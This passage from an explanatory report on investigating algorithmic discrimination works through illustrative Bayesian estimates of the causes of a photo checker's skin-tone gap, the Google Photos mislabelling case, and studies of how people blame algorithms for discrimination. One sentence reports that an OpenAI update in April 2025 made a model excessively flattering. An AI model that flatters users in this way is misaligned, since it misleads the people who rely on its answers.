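| Likelihood of finding no rule | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.0912 | 0.2052 | 0.0027 |
| Final probability | 30% | 69% | 1% |

The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the findings are independent given the cause. If one faulty webcam had supplied both the rendering settings and the photos for retraining, its fault could distort two findings, and the multiplication would count the same error twice.

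The smooth rise doesn't help distinguish skewed data from the camera as the cause, because it is equally likely under both. The retraining result accounts for nearly all the change in their relative probability, so the figure that needs the most scrutiny is the 0.2 chance that a gap caused by skewed data would survive retraining. Neto and colleagues found that face recognition was still about twice as error-prone for African faces after training on equal numbers of people from each group. If the investigators think the chance of survival is 50% instead, the probabilities become 52% for skewed data and 47% for the camera.

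A better test would therefore help the investigators more than better arithmetic. They could show the rejected photos to people who have not met the volunteers. If they can easily see that a darker-skinned volunteer's eyes are open and mouth is closed, the camera captured the necessary detail and a better model could have used it. If they can't, more training photos will not restore the detail the camera lost.

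The causes may also overlap. Better lighting alone might remove five points of an eight-point gap, and more varied training photos alone might remove four. These add up to more than eight because some photos fail only when the light is poor and the data is also skewed, so either fix would correct them. OpenAI described something similar after an April 2025 update made one of its models excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues report that the company wasn't sure of the cause but thought several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have produced the problem together.

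### The escape point and state of mind in the same case

Suppose the company tested the checker on 1,000 suitable photos before its release, including 50 of darker-skinned people. It rejected 44 (4.4%), below the company's limit of 5%. The individual results, which are still on file, show that it rejected 6 of the 50 darker-skinned people (12%) and 38 of the 950 others (4%). If the true rejection rate for darker-skinned people had also been 4%, six or more rejections would have occurred in only about one in 70 such tests.

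The test was small, but its results contained a clear warning. The problem went undetected at the reporting stage because nobody separated the results by skin tone. This is true whether the camera or the data caused the problem, so the company can correct its reporting before it finds out which.

Investigators need dates to establish state of mind. Suppose users began complaining in March, an engineer confirmed the gap in May, and the product manager read the engineer's message on 2 June and postponed the repair until autumn to avoid delaying another launch. From 2 June, the manager knowingly tolerated the gap. Before then, the support staff had reason to suspect a problem that the manager may not have heard about. Complaints are worth reading early in any investigation. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported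 38.3% of incidents.

The 1% probability covers only a deliberate rule. Someone who wanted the gap could also have chosen a bad webcam or a skewed set of photos on purpose. The manager's message gives an ordinary commercial reason for the delay, and nothing suggests that she wanted darker-skinned users to fail. The investigators should say that they found no evidence of intent, and list whose messages they read.

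### Applying the procedure to Google Photos

The evidence in the Google Photos case is too limited for even the first step of the procedure. Alciné's 80 mislabelled pictures showed one friend at one concert, so they are closer to one observation than to 80 and don't establish an error rate for Black users. Google later blocked the label, which prevented outsiders from measuring one. If Google kept the version from June 2015, it could still test that version on photos of many people with different skin tones, in good and bad light, and count how often it labelled each group as any kind of animal. This would also test Zunger's statement that the system labelled white people as dogs and seals.

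The same experiment would help show where the gap came from. Zunger blamed partly hidden faces and difficult lighting, while two former employees said the training data included too few Black people. The gap should nearly vanish for clear, well-lit faces if Zunger was right and the data was otherwise adequate, but some of it should remain if the former employees were right. The training records would show how many different Black people were in the photos and in what conditions. Retraining the model on photos of more Black people would be a stronger test than counting them.

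Under-representation probably played some part, because the former employees' account fits the long-term repairs that Zunger promised. But those employees are anonymous and spoke eight years later, so the probability is only moderate. The New York Times also reported that Google tried in 2019 to add dark-skinned people to the data for an Android face recognition feature. This suggests that the feature's data had included too few of them, but it is weak evidence about Photos in 2015.

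To find the escape point, an investigator would want the test plan, the list of employees who tried the app and the faults they reported. The former employees' claim that there were too few testers is consistent with testing having missed the problem. But a single fault report about the label dated before 28 June 2015 would show that at least one tester knew of the problem, and the investigator would then have to find out who read the report.

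There is evidence of a deliberate rule behind the later block, but no comparable evidence of one behind the original error. When The New York Times gave Google Lens, an image search tool, a photo of a dog, the tool suggested a breed. Given a photo of a gorilla, it returned pictures of other gorillas but did not name the animal. A tool that can match gorillas but doesn't name them probably has a rule against naming them. Microsoft's photo search found no animals of any kind, so its failure to find gorillas does not suggest such a rule.

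### When different kinds of evidence disagree

When two pieces of evidence seem to conflict, they often describe different versions of the system, different settings or different groups of users. Twitter found no racial bias when it tested its cropping software before release, but a later study found some. Before deciding that one test was wrong, an investigator should check whether both used the same model, similar photos and the same measure.

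Matched-pair tests and group statistics can also give different results while both are correct. Suppose changing only the skin tone in a photo never affects the photo checker's decision, but darker-skinned users still have three times as many rejections. The matched pairs rule out a direct response to skin tone, so the cause must be something that accompanies skin tone among the users, such as older phones. The group statistics show that darker-skinned users are still harmed.

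If a document conflicts with a measurement, the investigator should prefer whichever bears more directly on the disputed fact. A count of the people in a dataset is better evidence about the data than a memo claiming that "the data is balanced", but the memo is better evidence of what a manager believed when she approved the release. A legal decision may be consistent with both the document and the measurement, as the South Wales Police case showed.

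### Common errors of inference

Offensiveness is some evidence that an error was deliberate, because a person who wanted to insult someone might choose that output. But accidents can be offensive too, and people notice and share those much more than harmless ones. Suppose one discriminatory error in 1,000 is deliberate, and that all deliberate errors but only 5% of accidental ones are grossly offensive. A grossly offensive error then has about a 2% chance of being deliberate. That is about 20 times the chance for discriminatory errors in general, but accidents are so much more common that they still account for nearly all grossly offensive errors.

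Finding no discriminatory rule in the code is only weak evidence that the developer did not intend to discriminate. A prejudiced developer can instead discriminate through the choice of data, a proxy or one of many trained models, or through the instructions given to people who rate the model's answers. Ezell and colleagues mention a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities, which an incident database attributed to "distributional bias". They point out that fuller records could show whether the raters' instructions had biased their feedback. Those instructions might be in a contractor's training manual, which a search of the code would not find.

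A successful repair doesn't prove what caused the error. Blocking the gorilla label would have worked whether the cause was the data, the lighting or a malicious employee. If the photo checker's owner lowers the score that a photo needs to pass, rejections may almost disappear for both groups, whatever the cause. A repair is good evidence only if it changes the suspected cause and little else, and if repairs aimed at the rival causes fail. Obermeyer and colleagues came close to this in their experiment by changing only what the health program predicted. The evidence is even stronger if the error returns when the developers undo the repair.

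Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings, so explanations from the party at fault need independent support. Suppose a company would blame its data in 90% of cases where nobody knew of the problem and 80% of cases where a manager did. If the odds were even beforehand, hearing the company blame its data moves them only to nine to eight in favour of nobody having known. But assuming that the company is lying would be as careless as taking its word, because its engineers may be the only people who know how the system works, and an investigator can check a detailed explanation. Admissions that hurt the speaker deserve more weight, such as the police chiefs' written acknowledgement that the higher threshold had reduced bias.

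### How people judge discrimination by algorithms

People's reactions to an incident depend partly on whether they think a person or a program made the decision. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, asked people to read about a company that hired almost no women because either a program or a human resources specialist had rated them poorly. Readers rated the program's prejudice at 54 out of 100 and the specialist's at 72. In a larger study, average outrage was 61 for the program and 73 for the specialist. People were also less likely to find the company legally liable when a program had discriminated.

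The women in both stories lost the same jobs, so a mild public reaction is poor evidence that the harm was small. Public reaction is also a poor measure of intent. A score of 54 is quite high given that a program can't dislike anyone, and some readers may have been thinking of the people behind it. In a further experiment by Bigman and colleagues, outrage averaged 5.8 out of 7 when readers were told that the programmers' employer was hostile to women, and 5.0 when they were told that it treated women equally. An employer's reputation can be relevant background, as it is in court, but it doesn't show how this program came to discriminate. Cowgill and colleagues found no measurable difference in bias between programs written by male and female engineers.

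The findings are mixed. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported four studies with 1,252 participants in which people thought the algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. The larger set of studies is better evidence for the usual direction, but the effect evidently depends on details that researchers have not identified.

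Lower outrage also does not necessarily mean less willingness to act. Akay, Kanero and Bagci (2026), in *When AI is sexist*, found that people in Türkiye and the United States considered discrimination by AI less threatening to women than discrimination by humans, but were equally willing to support action for women's equal treatment. Sarial‐Abi and Giannetti (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, found that members of legally protected groups reacted more negatively when an algorithm seemed to sort people into social categories as humans do. They did so even when the algorithm's flaw came from unrepresentative data, so telling the people affected that only the data was at fault may not reassure them.

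People shift some of the blame they withhold from software to the humans around it. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that concerns about fairness increased blame for an AI system's developer and user but hardly affected blame for the system itself. That is sensible in principle, since only people can be at fault, but the public may blame the wrong people. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a Dutch experiment in which 2,483 participants held public bodies as responsible for discrimination by algorithms as for discrimination by humans. However, they held a body more responsible if it had developed the algorithm than if it had bought it. A buyer may know less about the training data, but it still decides whether to test the product and whether to keep using it.

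Employees who work alongside the software may get too much of the blame. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) described a two-member team that had made discriminatory loan decisions, but did not say which member was at fault. Observers rated a human member's responsibility at 64 out of 100 if the other member was an AI system and 55 if it was a person. People who imagined themselves in the team showed the same pattern. These were imagined cases, and the researchers had not registered their plans in advance, but the effect appeared in all four of their studies. In a real bank, an investigator should check what the loan officer could see. An officer who reviews one application at a time may find every refusal plausible, because a gap between groups shows up only in the combined results.
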